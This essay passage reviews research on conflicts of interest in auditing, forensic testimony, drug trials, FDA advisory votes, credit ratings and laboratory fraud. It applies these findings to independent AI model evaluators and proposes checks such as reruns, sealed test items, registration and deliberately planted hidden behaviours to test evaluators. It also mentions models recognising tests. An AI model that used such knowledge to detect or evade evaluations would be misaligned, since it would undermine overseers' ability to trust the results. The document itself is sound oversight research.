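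Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested the idea on 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Those who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The gap is modest, but it appeared without a real client, a fee or any prospect of future work. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because the consent form mentioned auditor bias and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a criminal conviction.

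In a second experiment, 112 people who were not professional auditors worked in groups of four. One played the buyer of a company, one the seller, and the other two their agents. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the researchers an estimate of the company's value. They could earn a bonus for coming close to a panel of professors' estimate, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents realised that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the professors'.

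This gap did not differ significantly between agents who received a flat fee, a share of their client's gains or a chance of future business. But the experiment had only 56 agents, or about nine for each combination of role and payment, so it could easily have missed a real effect, and changing how evaluators are paid might still help. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, all the agents received a flat fee and the bias appeared again. A few minutes of friendly conversation with the client beforehand made no clear difference.

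The agents had to advise one side and then judge neutrally. An AI evaluator has a similar problem if it helps a developer write its safety policy and later judges whether the developer has followed it. An evaluator that only runs tests has less of this problem.

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) studied experienced professionals who believed the work was real. The researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two methods of assessing sex offenders, in return for later scoring case files for pay. When 108 of them came back to do the scoring, a lawyer spoke to each for about 15 minutes. He told half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. They all then scored the same offenders.

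Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider a large effect. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that scores on one method, a psychopathy checklist, differed by about three points on average. When the researchers compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary scoring error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. Not every expert was biased, as Murrie says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. But when the researchers later sent the experts their scores, the experts tended to think that other kinds of expert were at risk of bias, rather than themselves.

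The effect was smaller with the other, more standardised method. This suggests that an AI benchmark with a fixed answer key would leave less room for bias than a judgement about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany an ambiguous case of alleged child abuse. Participants working for the defence, for the alleged victim's lawyer and for the court did not differ significantly in how credible they found the allegation, but those working for the defence chose more evidence against it than those working for the victim's lawyer. Half of the participants used a structured method, listing each piece of evidence and marking whether it fitted each possible explanation, but this did not significantly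 reduce the bias. An experiment described in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* suggests that bias towards the hiring side is more likely when the evidence has no blatant flaws. AI evaluators often have to interpret evidence of this kind, for example when a model completes part of a dangerous task.

Experts also choose which side to work for. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about working on death penalty cases. Eighteen would work only for the defence, none would work only for the prosecution, and 42 would refuse all such cases. The eighteen tended to be strongly against the death penalty. If people who worry about AI are likewise more willing to become evaluators, randomly assigning evaluators to developers would not remove a bias that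 most evaluators share.

Researchers could run a version of the forensic experiment with AI evaluators fairly cheaply. They would give the evaluators identical test records, tell some that a developer had commissioned the review and others that a regulator or a worried donor had, and compare their conclusions.

### Disclosing a conflict

METR says it discloses conflicts of interest. Disclosure lets readers take a conflict into account, but it may also change how the person with the conflict behaves.

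Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. According to *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, they divided 146 students into advisers and estimators and asked them to value the money in six jars, which held between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers could handle the jars for as long as they liked. Estimators did best by being accurate, but advisers with a conflict gained when estimators guessed high. These advisers exaggerated more when estimators knew about the conflict.

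Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they feel entitled to once the other person has been warned, or because they want to make up for the distrust they expect. Recipients did not discount the advice enough.

The increase in bias has appeared again in similar experiments. Medical Xpress (2014) describes one with 97 pairs, where advisers who had seen more of a grid helped others estimate how many of its dots were filled in. Sah's *Understanding the (perverse) effects of disclosing conflicts of interest* (2019) repeated the main study of advisers from a 2011 paper by Cain and colleagues and also found that advice was more biased with disclosure. According to FORRT's record of that replication, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, disclosure had little or no effect on the people receiving the advice, who did not discount it more than people who did not know about the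 conflict.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can increase or reduce an adviser's bias. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019), Sah found that disclosure reminds advisers of how people in their position normally behave. It tended to increase bias when ordinary participants played financial advisers, a role in which they expected self-interest, and to reduce bias when they played medical advisers, who are supposed to put patients first. Disclosure also typically reduced bias among real financial and medical professionals.

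AI evaluators are professionals who say they aim to be impartial, so they may respond more like Sah's professionals than like students valuing jars of money. But a doctor knows that the patient comes first, whereas an AI evaluator could see either the developer or the public as the client. If the evaluator sees the developer as the client, a reminder to put the client first might help the developer. Disclosures might therefore work better if they included whom the evaluation is meant to serve, not just payments and past jobs.

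Readers may also need something to compare the report with. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that people discounted biased advice better when they also saw unbiased advice. For an AI evaluation, this would mean publishing a second opinion from someone without the same conflict of interest.

### Back-checks for AI evaluations

The back-checks in Gujarat worked because a second team could return to the plant two weeks later and take the same measurement. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch proved little. But honest errors should fall on both sides of the true figure, and the auditors' errors mostly favoured the plants. Benchmarks are the easiest AI evaluations to check in a similar way, because a second team could rerun the test.

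The second team would need the same version of the model, with the same safeguards, prompts, tools and number of attempts. The developer would have to keep that version available even after replacing it. A rerun could expose invented scores, lenient grading or omitted bad results, but not a poor choice of questions, because both teams would get the same misleading score.

A second team could instead start from scratch, which would also check how hard the first team had tried to draw out the model's best performance. If the second team got higher performance from the model, it might simply have been more skilled. Suspicion would be more justified if second teams repeatedly did this, especially where the first evaluator had the most to lose by upsetting the developer.

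Random checks deter less when there are few reports to check. A Gujarat audit team could take up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, a team with 15 plants would have had a 96% chance of at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁵). At the same rate, an AI evaluator that published four reports a year would have a 59% chance. Checking every evaluation that affects an important decision would make more sense, though it would be expensive when the original work took weeks.

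Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal to check a monitor by randomly changing the thing it monitors and seeing whether it reports the change. In AI, an independent body could have a developer plant a defect by switching off a safeguard, adding fake incidents to a log or training a hidden behaviour into a copy of the model. Unlike with a rerun, the body would know in advance what a competent and honest evaluator ought to find. An evaluator that missed the defect might lack skill rather than honesty, but either problem would be worth knowing about. The main weakness is that the developer would usually have to plant the defect, so it could tip off an evaluator it liked or make the defect too easy to find.

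Sealed test items are questions that an outside body keeps from both the developer and the evaluator until the test. If a model does much better on published questions than on sealed ones of equal difficulty, it may have seen the published questions in training. AVERI's pilot applied part of this idea, since Google could not see the test prompts. But sealed items mainly check the developer, and an evaluator could still misreport the results. The questions also stop being secret if the developer can record them during the test.

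Other AI evaluations are much harder to check. Repeating a human uplift study requires new participants, and the model may be out of date before they finish. An embedded evaluator's account of a company's internal practices is hard to verify because few outsiders have the same access and the practices may soon change. Even an unannounced rerun may fail if the model recognises the second test as easily as the first, because both teams would then get the same false result.

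Repeating a measurement also cannot show whether an evaluator was right to call a risk acceptable. But a second panel could review the same evidence without knowing who commissioned the evaluation or what the first panel concluded. If the panels disagreed, readers would learn that the conclusion depended partly on who made it. Agreement would be less informative, because both panels would probably come from the same small field and might share its assumptions.

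## Statistical studies of funding, fees, advisers and job moves

Experiments like the one on pollution auditors in Gujarat are rare, because regulators seldom let researchers randomly assign who pays whom. Most evidence on conflicts of interest comes from records of drug trials, committee votes, approval dates and careers. These records cover thousands of real decisions, many with large sums at stake. But companies choose which studies to fund and which people to hire, so a gap between sponsored and independent work may partly reflect those choices rather than bias.

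### Who pays for a study

The most thorough comparison of drug trials by funder is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It drew on 75 papers, which compared more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored trials reported favourable results on how well a treatment works 1.27 times as often as other trials (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. At the first ratio, if 60 of every 100 other trials favoured the treatment, about 76 of every 100 sponsored trials would. Only four papers compared results on harms, too few to show whether sponsored trials understate them.

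Careless methods do not explain the gap. Reviewers check trials against a standard list that covers, for example, whether the researchers allocated patients at random and accounted for dropouts. Sponsored trials did as well as others on most of these checks, and better at blinding (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment). The Cochrane reviewers concluded that there was an industry bias that the standard checks could not explain. An AI evaluation could likewise pass every check on a standard list and still favour the developer.

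Systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question, show a similar pattern. In Cochrane's *Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews* (2019), reviews with financial conflicts reached favourable conclusions 1.98 times as often as reviews without them (1.26 to 3.11). Their numerical results did not clearly differ, so conflicted authors may have drawn more favourable conclusions from similar numbers. This evidence is weaker, because only two studies compared numerical results and eight of the ten studies did little to rule out other differences between the two groups of reviews.

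The direction of the bias seems to depend on who is paying. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of artificial sweeteners and body weight. It reports that authors with ties to the food industry usually reached favourable conclusions, but that competitors of the sweetener industry had funded all four of these authors' unfavourable reviews.

The results of bisphenol A studies differ even more sharply by funder. This chemical, found in some plastics and can linings, imitates the hormone oestrogen. In a 2005 article in *Environmental Health Perspectives*, Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes counted animal studies of low doses. Of 104 studies with government funding, 94 reported significant effects, while none of the 11 industry-funded studies did. Vom Saal and Hughes, who thought regulators were underestimating the danger, pointed out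 that some industry studies used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen. But university scientists usually gain more from publishing an effect than from finding none, so the difference alone does not show which group was closer to the truth.

### How a careful study can favour its sponsor

A sponsor can influence the result before a trial begins by choosing what to compare the drug with. A new drug looks better when compared with a weak drug, or with a good drug given at too low a dose. Grysman (2021) notes that antidepressants seem to work about equally well overall, and suggests that differences in relative dose may be one reason individual trials favour one drug over another. Human uplift studies of AI involve a similar choice. A new model will seem to add less danger if the comparison group can use last year's model than if it has only internet search.

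The choice of endpoint also matters. A heart drug may widen arteries without preventing heart attacks, and it would look successful in a trial that measured only the arteries. In AI evaluation, a developer might prefer the biology benchmark on which its model does worst, since a low score looks reassuring.

After a trial, a sponsor can leave out unfavourable results by withholding the whole trial or, for example, by reporting only the three outcomes that improved out of ten measured. It can also word the conclusion more favourably than the results justify. The 2017 Cochrane review found that results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies than in others. Among the sweetener reviews, all five that drew favourable conclusions from unfavourable results had authors with conflicts of interest, although the industry had sponsored none of them.

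Industry funding does not always inflate a study's results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal experiments on cholesterol drugs and found larger benefits in the independent ones. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies concluded in the drug's favour, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible reason for industry's smaller estimates is that a company loses money if its animal experiments mislead it about whether to pay for human trials. An AI developer may similarly want accurate tests for its own decisions and flattering ones for publication.

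### Whether sponsors back likelier winners

Defenders of industry research reasonably reply to these comparisons that companies tend to pay for trials of their most promising products, because after years of work on a drug they have a good idea of whether it will succeed. Sponsored trials would then have better results even if everyone ran and reported them fairly.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, tested this reply by comparing differently funded trials of the same psychiatric drugs. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the only funder of 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor was more effective in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding. All 17 trials compared the same two drugs, so Effexor's quality cannot explain the difference.

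Her method compares a drug's advantage in trials that its maker sponsored with its advantage in other trials. The table shows the calculation for paroxetine, another antidepressant. Patients count as improved if their depression score fell by at least half.

| | Maker sponsored the trial | Maker did not sponsor it |
|---|---|---|
| Improved on paroxetine | 47% | 25% |
| Improved on placebo | 31% | 23% |
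| **Advantage of paroxetine** | **16 points** | **2 points** |

The sponsorship effect for this pair is 16 − 2, or 14 percentage points. To combine 509 published trials of many drugs, Oostrom used a regression, which in simplified form is:

y = α + β·Sponsor + γ·X + G + ε

Here y is a drug's advantage over the placebo or, if the trial had no placebo, over the least effective drug in the trial. Sponsor is 1 if the drug's maker was involved and 0 if not, and X covers the publication date and the type of rating scale. G is a separate constant for each drug in each pairing, so β, the sponsorship effect, depends only on differences between trials of the same pair. α is a general constant, and ε is unexplained variation.

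The estimate of β was 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average advantage of 0.35. Part of this could reflect timing, because sponsored trials tend to come earlier in a drug's life, but the estimate was still 0.14 after adjusting for years since approval. The effect was 0.25 when Oostrom compared only trials with industry funding, where each company had a reason to favour its own drug, and 0.16 for pairs of drugs with at least one independent trial. Most of the evidence concerns antidepressants, and there were too few antipsychotic trials to tell whether the effect exists for those drugs.

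Companies did test more effective drugs, as defenders had argued, but they also chose weaker competitors, as critics had suspected. Sponsorship still made a large difference when neither the drugs nor the competitors varied.

Most of the remaining difference seems to come from unpublished trials. Among trials comparing the same two drugs, sponsored and other trials were similar in dose, length and number of patients, so the dosing problem that Grysman describes does not explain the effect here. But sponsored trials were much more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well. Oostrom had results for only 23% of the relevant antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. When she filled the gap using the unpublished trials she did have, the sponsorship effect fell by about 50% to 90%, depending on her assumptions.

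These percentages are rough because nobody knows what the missing trials found. The design differences she could measure explained about 4% of the effect, but the margin of error ran up to 45%, and she could not measure some differences, such as how closely doctors monitored patients. If AI evaluation works similarly, readers would need to know how many evaluations a developer commissioned, as well as how well the evaluators carried out the published ones.

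### What trial registration changed

Researchers register a trial by publishing its plan, including the main outcome, before they enrol patients. Others can then see if the researchers change the main outcome or never report the results. In 2005, leading medical journals began to require registration for any trial they published.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-treatment trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

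Kaplan and Irvin suspect that earlier researchers measured many things and then highlighted whichever had improved. Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. Without registration, researchers could have presented these as the main results, and the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

However, registration and date coincide completely in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused the decline. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a few possibilities. Placebo use was about as common before as after, and nearly all the later trials had some industry support, which would be expected to make results more favourable. They also discuss whether companies were running out of effective new heart drugs. Patients in the comparison groups may also have received better routine care, which would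 leave less for a new treatment to improve.

The main outcomes also changed. Ten of the 17 earlier successes were on measures such as artery width, blood pressure or weight, while only four of the 25 later trials used such a measure as the main outcome. This change cannot explain the whole decline, because about half of the earlier trials that measured events such as deaths, heart attacks or strokes succeeded, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

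Oostrom provides separate evidence on registration. The sponsorship effect was smaller after 2005 and smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, though the second difference was only marginally significant. Journals and regulators were also demanding other kinds of openness at the time, so she could not isolate the effect of registration either. Kaplan and Irvin's trials were so large that most were published regardless of the result, so registration would have worked mainly by stopping researchers from changing which outcome they reported. In Oostrom's sample, it would have worked mainly by exposing unpublished trials.

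A register of AI evaluations could do both if it listed each evaluation before testing began, with the main measure and the result that would count as dangerous. Evaluators sometimes need to change a test when a model does something unexpected, but they could report the change and label the new result exploratory. Someone would also have to enforce the rules. A 2007 US law requires many drug trials to report their results, but Oostrom cites estimates from 2020 that fewer than half complied and that the government had never fined anyone.

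### Votes by FDA advisers

Before deciding on a drug, the FDA often consults a committee of outside experts, many of whom have worked for drug companies. At a 2005 meeting about three painkillers, 93% of the votes from advisers who had consulted for the manufacturers favoured the drugs, compared with 56% of the votes from other advisers. Without the first group's votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three off the market.

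Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied 221 meetings of FDA drug advisory committees held between 2001 and 2004. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over its disclosure of advisers' interests. Advisers declared a conflict in 28% of their appearances, and about 1% of committee members' appearances ended in recusal. At meetings that voted on a particular drug, excluding the conflicted advisers would usually have made the vote less favourable to the drug but would never have changed the outcome.

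The individual votes did not follow financial interests closely. Advisers with ties to the drug's maker were 0.74 times as likely as their colleagues to vote for it, but this figure comes from only 11 meetings and is too uncertain (0.39 to 1.39) to show an effect in either direction. Advisers with ties to a competitor were 1.20 times as likely to vote for the drug (1.12 to 1.28), although its approval might hurt that competitor. Experts who work with drug companies may think better of new drugs in general.

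*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a larger dataset, of 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers between 1997 and 2011, to separate different kinds of tie. Compared with advisers who had no ties, those whose only ties were to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, and those who sat on an advisory board for the maker and no other company had 4.97 times the odds. Advisers with ties to both the maker and its competitors did not differ significantly from those with no ties.

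Odds ratios make differences look larger than percentages do. If 60% of advisers without ties voted for a drug, the first ratio would mean that about 69% of those with ties only to its maker did, and the second that about 88% of those on the maker's advisory board did. Even the larger gap does not show that money changed anyone's mind, because a company may invite experts who already favor its drug. Recusal would remove their votes either way, but paying them less would not change their votes if they already favored the drug.

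An AI evaluator that works with several rival developers may have less reason to favour any one of them, but it could still be lenient towards the industry as a whole, as Lurie's result on competitors hints. Lists of direct payments can miss ties through other organisations. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* examined FDA committee members from advocacy groups that received drug company funding and recorded cases where nobody had disclosed the connection at the meeting.

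### Drug user fees and deadlines

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 lets the FDA charge drug companies to help pay for its reviews. In return, the FDA agreed to work to deadlines, and by 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008), the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

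Fees from drug companies covered about half the cost of the FDA's new drug reviews in 2008. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, the agency spent $1.36 billion from fees and $399 million from Congress in the 2025 fiscal year, so about 77% of the money came from fees. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, says the programme has largely eliminated delays in approving drugs and made the United States one of the first countries to approve new medicines. The FDA's authority to collect the fees will expire on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

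The FDA pools the fees that companies pay, and the law sets a revenue target for each year. One more approval therefore brings in little or no extra money, and a company cannot buy an approval by paying its fee. In terms of the shading condition, a favourable decision on a drug is worth about the same to the agency as an unfavourable one. Any influence from fees is more likely to come through the renewal of the fee programme every five years and through the review deadlines.

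Daniel Carpenter, whose work on the FDA's reputation supports a more favourable view of the agency, and two colleagues reported in March 2008 that drugs approved close to a deadline later had more safety problems. The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published a correction that July. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected data showed that 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received the FDA's most serious warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five warnings but said that many were also missing from the FDA's records. The corrected rates represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors can change them noticeably.

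Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied the question again with more years of data and more types of safety problem. They found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines and these approvals again had more problems afterwards. They suggest that officials run short of time in the final stage of a review, when they settle the label warnings and the plans for managing risks. A missed deadline is visible at once and may threaten the agency's funding, while the harm from a rushed decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

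However, difficult drugs may take longer to review, so more of them would reach the deadline undecided, and they might cause more problems no matter how long the FDA took. Carpenter and colleagues used statistical matching to compare similar drugs, but matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the 2012 analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also responded to the earlier study, so each side had a stake in the answer.

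If deadlines do harm decisions, they could harm an AI evaluator's decisions even if the developer pays it nothing. An evaluator that receives a model shortly before release may have time to run the tests but not to investigate an odd result or write proper caveats. Giving evaluators the right to postpone the release, or to state publicly that the testing was incomplete, would address this more directly than changing their funding.

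### Credit ratings and the issuer-pays problem

Credit rating agencies judge how likely companies and governments are to repay their debts. Investors once paid for these ratings, but since the 1970s the borrower has usually paid. A borrower that dislikes a rating can hire another agency to rate its next bond, so agencies have a reason to be generous. Many critics blamed this arrangement for the high ratings given to risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis.

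The two largest rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers at different times, which allowed a comparison like Oostrom's. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings while only Moody's was charging issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match. The rise was limited to bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in larger fees. Another change at Standard & Poor's that year could explain the rise only if it mainly affected these bonds.

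An AI developer that pays its evaluator and can replace it is in much the same position as a bond issuer with its rating agency. Charging the reports' users instead has its own drawback, because people can often get the findings without paying. A levy on all developers, with someone else choosing the evaluator, would avoid both problems but would need a law or a binding agreement.

### People who leave for industry

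Rating analysts may also hope to work for the companies they rate. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia compared the ratings given by analysts who made this move with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before leaving, the analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not of other companies they rated, so general leniency is unlikely to explain the inflation. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found a similar pattern among US patent examiners, who granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them.

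The prospect of a new job can also encourage good work. In *The Job Rating Game* (2020), Elisabeth Kempf found that investment banks were more likely to hire the more accurate analysts, but that those they hired had not been more accurate than their colleagues when rating securities their future employer was selling. A ban on all such moves might therefore remove a reason to do careful work, while a rule that kept analysts from rating securities sold by likely future employers would target the cases where the bias appeared.

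Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) seem to respond differently to career prospects. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had tended to enforce the law harder, judging by measures such as the damages collected and whether the chief executive was among the defendants. The study found some signs of the opposite pattern among lawyers based in Washington.

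Studies of the FDA provide less evidence about how job prospects affect decisions. In a 2016 *BMJ* article, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 medical reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry. Bien and Prasad did not test whether these 15 had been more lenient toward drug companies than other reviewers, so their study shows that such moves were common but not that they affected approvals. Counts of AI evaluators who join developers have the same limitation.

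### Why the findings differ

The job-move studies disagree partly because employers want different things. A company can benefit directly when an analyst overrates its debt. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC needs someone who knows how the agency wins, and an SEC lawyer can demonstrate this knowledge by winning cases. An AI developer might hire an evaluator for either reason. Its safety team may want the person who found the most serious flaw in its last model, while its executives may prefer someone who has never delayed a release.

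The researchers also measured different things. Cornaggia and colleagues could compare two ratings of the same company, but deHaan and colleagues had to compare different cases because the SEC brought each case only once. Lawyers with good job prospects may have been more talented or received stronger cases, and would then have won more even if they had been slightly lenient. Tough enforcement also isn't necessarily accurate, because a lawyer who wants to impress may pursue a case too far.

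Career records do not identify people who wanted a job but did not get one. Some analysts may have inflated ratings in the hope of an offer that never came. A study that compares analysts who left with those who stayed counts them among those who stayed, which makes the two groups look more alike. For the same reason, a comparison between AI evaluators who joined a developer and those who did not would tend to understate any effect of job prospects.

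None of these studies can easily detect a bias that everyone shares. Oostrom could compare industry-funded trials with some that had no industry funding, and Pham-Kanter could compare advisers who had ties to the companies concerned with advisers who had none. If nearly all AI evaluators depend on developers for access, or share the same donors and training, there is no unaffected group to compare them with.

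There are also too few AI evaluation reports for most of these methods. A simple comparison would need about 540 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect the size of Oostrom's, 0.17 standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level. For an effect of 0.85, the largest difference in the experiment on forensic experts, it would need about 22 in each group. If a few dozen evaluations showed no difference between funders, they could rule out a very large bias but not one the size Oostrom found in drug trials.

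## Case histories from drug and chemical regulation

A single decision can be instructive even when there are too few cases for statistics, provided enough of the record is public. Lawsuits and official inquiries have made public the files on several disputed drug and chemical decisions, so outsiders can see who wrote a report, who objected and who prevailed. One such case can prove that a safeguard can fail or work, but not how often it does, because people mostly investigate decisions that already look suspicious.

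### Industrial Bio-Test and the rules that followed

By the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. *Faking It*, Schneider's 1983 magazine investigation, reports that IBT ran an estimated 35% to 40% of the country's toxicology tests. Regulators relied on its reports when they approved pesticides, drugs, soaps and food additives.

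Many of the results were worthless. A faulty watering system flooded one animal room, and 80% of the animals in a two-year study there died. Philip Smith, a technician, told a grand jury that a manager gave him a table showing that almost no mice had died early in a study of two farm chemicals. The colleague who looked after the mice had told him that a huge number had died. Too few of the comparison animals had survived, so another manager told Smith to use figures from a different company's study instead. When a Canadian regulator became suspicious and asked for the raw data, Smith spent most of his working time for four or five months inventing records that matched the false table, and the regulator accepted them.

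IBT's largest customer was the chemical company Monsanto. Paul Wright, a toxicologist, left Monsanto for IBT in 1971, supervised tests of a Monsanto antibacterial agent used in soap, and returned to Monsanto 18 months later as its manager of toxicology. Prosecutors said he then wrote parts of IBT's report on the agent. Documents from later lawsuits show that Monsanto also asked IBT to stop calling another Monsanto chemical "slightly tumorigenic" and say instead that it "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and IBT agreed.

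In 1976 the FDA noticed inconsistent data in one IBT study and began to investigate. *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1983) reported that by July 1983 the EPA had judged 801 IBT tests invalid, on 140 chemicals that were still on sale. That October, a federal court in Chicago convicted three former IBT managers, including Wright, of mail fraud and of lying to the government (EPA, 1983).

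Few cases in regulatory science have such strong evidence of fraud, including sworn testimony and convictions. The case also shows that customers may reward a laboratory for favourable results. One Justice Department investigator told Schneider that IBT grew because "companies knew this was the place to get the results they wanted". Requests for raw data failed to expose the fraud when the laboratory could take its time preparing the data and send them by post. The fraud came out once investigators went through the files themselves and questioned the technicians under oath.

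The FDA responded in 1978 with rules called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), and the EPA adopted similar ones in 1983. Henry and Conrad (2007), in *Scientific and Legal Perspectives on Science Generated for Regulatory Activities*, describe three main requirements. A laboratory must write a protocol setting out each study's aims and methods, follow written procedures for collecting data, and keep records full enough for someone else to check its work later. Henry and Conrad worked for the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association, and defend the rules as stricter than normal university practice. They say readers of a GLP study can be confident that the laboratory followed its protocol, took the measurements it claimed and reported them accurately. But they concede that the rules do not ensure that the results are reproducible or correctly interpreted.

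The rules therefore provide little evidence of method validity, which is whether a test measures what its users say it measures, and does so well enough to support their claims. Similarly, perfect logs of every prompt and answer in an AI evaluation would show that nobody invented the scores, but not that the questions were relevant to the danger.

### When a rule against fraud shuts out other evidence

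This gap mattered in the dispute over bisphenol A, the plastics chemical whose study results differ sharply by funder. In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (2008), Myers, vom Saal and colleagues objected that the FDA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had relied mainly on two industry-funded GLP studies in declaring the chemical safe. The agencies gave much less weight to hundreds of university and government studies, many of which reported harm at low doses. Few university laboratories follow GLP, so a rule written to stop fraud by commercial laboratories now favoured those laboratories.

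Myers and colleagues argued that some of the GLP studies could not have found the effect. Bisphenol A imitates oestrogen, so a good test should include a positive control, a group of animals given a real oestrogen to check that the test can detect one. In two earlier GLP studies, the positive control showed no effect, and a US government panel treated these experiments as failures and refused to use them. Another study used the strain of rat that vom Saal had criticised before, which responds only to more than 100 times the oestrogen dose in a contraceptive pill. Neither the failed controls nor the choice of rat broke the GLP rules.

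Tyl (2009), who directed two of the criticised studies, replied in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* that university studies were often too small and too unlike human exposure to settle a question of safety. Her studies used about 30 animals of each sex at each dose, while a well-known study from vom Saal's laboratory reported enlarged prostates in groups of six or seven male mice. Two larger studies had failed to repeat that finding. Some university researchers also injected the chemical, but people mostly swallow it, and the gut and liver then deactivate more than 95% of it before it reaches the rest of the body. A study funded by the Japanese government under GLP had found no effects either, so industry money could not explain every negative result.

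Both sides had a stake, because Tyl was defending her own work and many of her critics had written the studies that the agencies set aside. Their arguments are also compatible, since a large, well-documented study can use an insensitive test, and a sensitive test can produce a false alarm in a small sample. Neither argument justifies using GLP to decide which studies to read. According to *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies to Assess Human Exposure*, the agencies did roughly that. They had said they would consider all the evidence, but their own guidelines left out nearly 1,000 studies.

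Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, who criticized the GLP rules in *Good Laboratory Practices* (2009), accepted their original purpose of making fraud less likely. US agencies then tried a compromise called CLARITY-BPA, in which a government laboratory dosed rats with BPA under GLP and university teams examined tissue from the same animals. When the main results came out in 2018, the FDA saw little sign of harm at low doses, but several of the university researchers disagreed. In 2023 EFSA, which by then was considering university studies, cut its estimate of a safe daily intake of BPA by a factor of 20,000. Newer studies account for part of the change, and Germany's risk assessment institute and the European Medicines Agency both objected to it.

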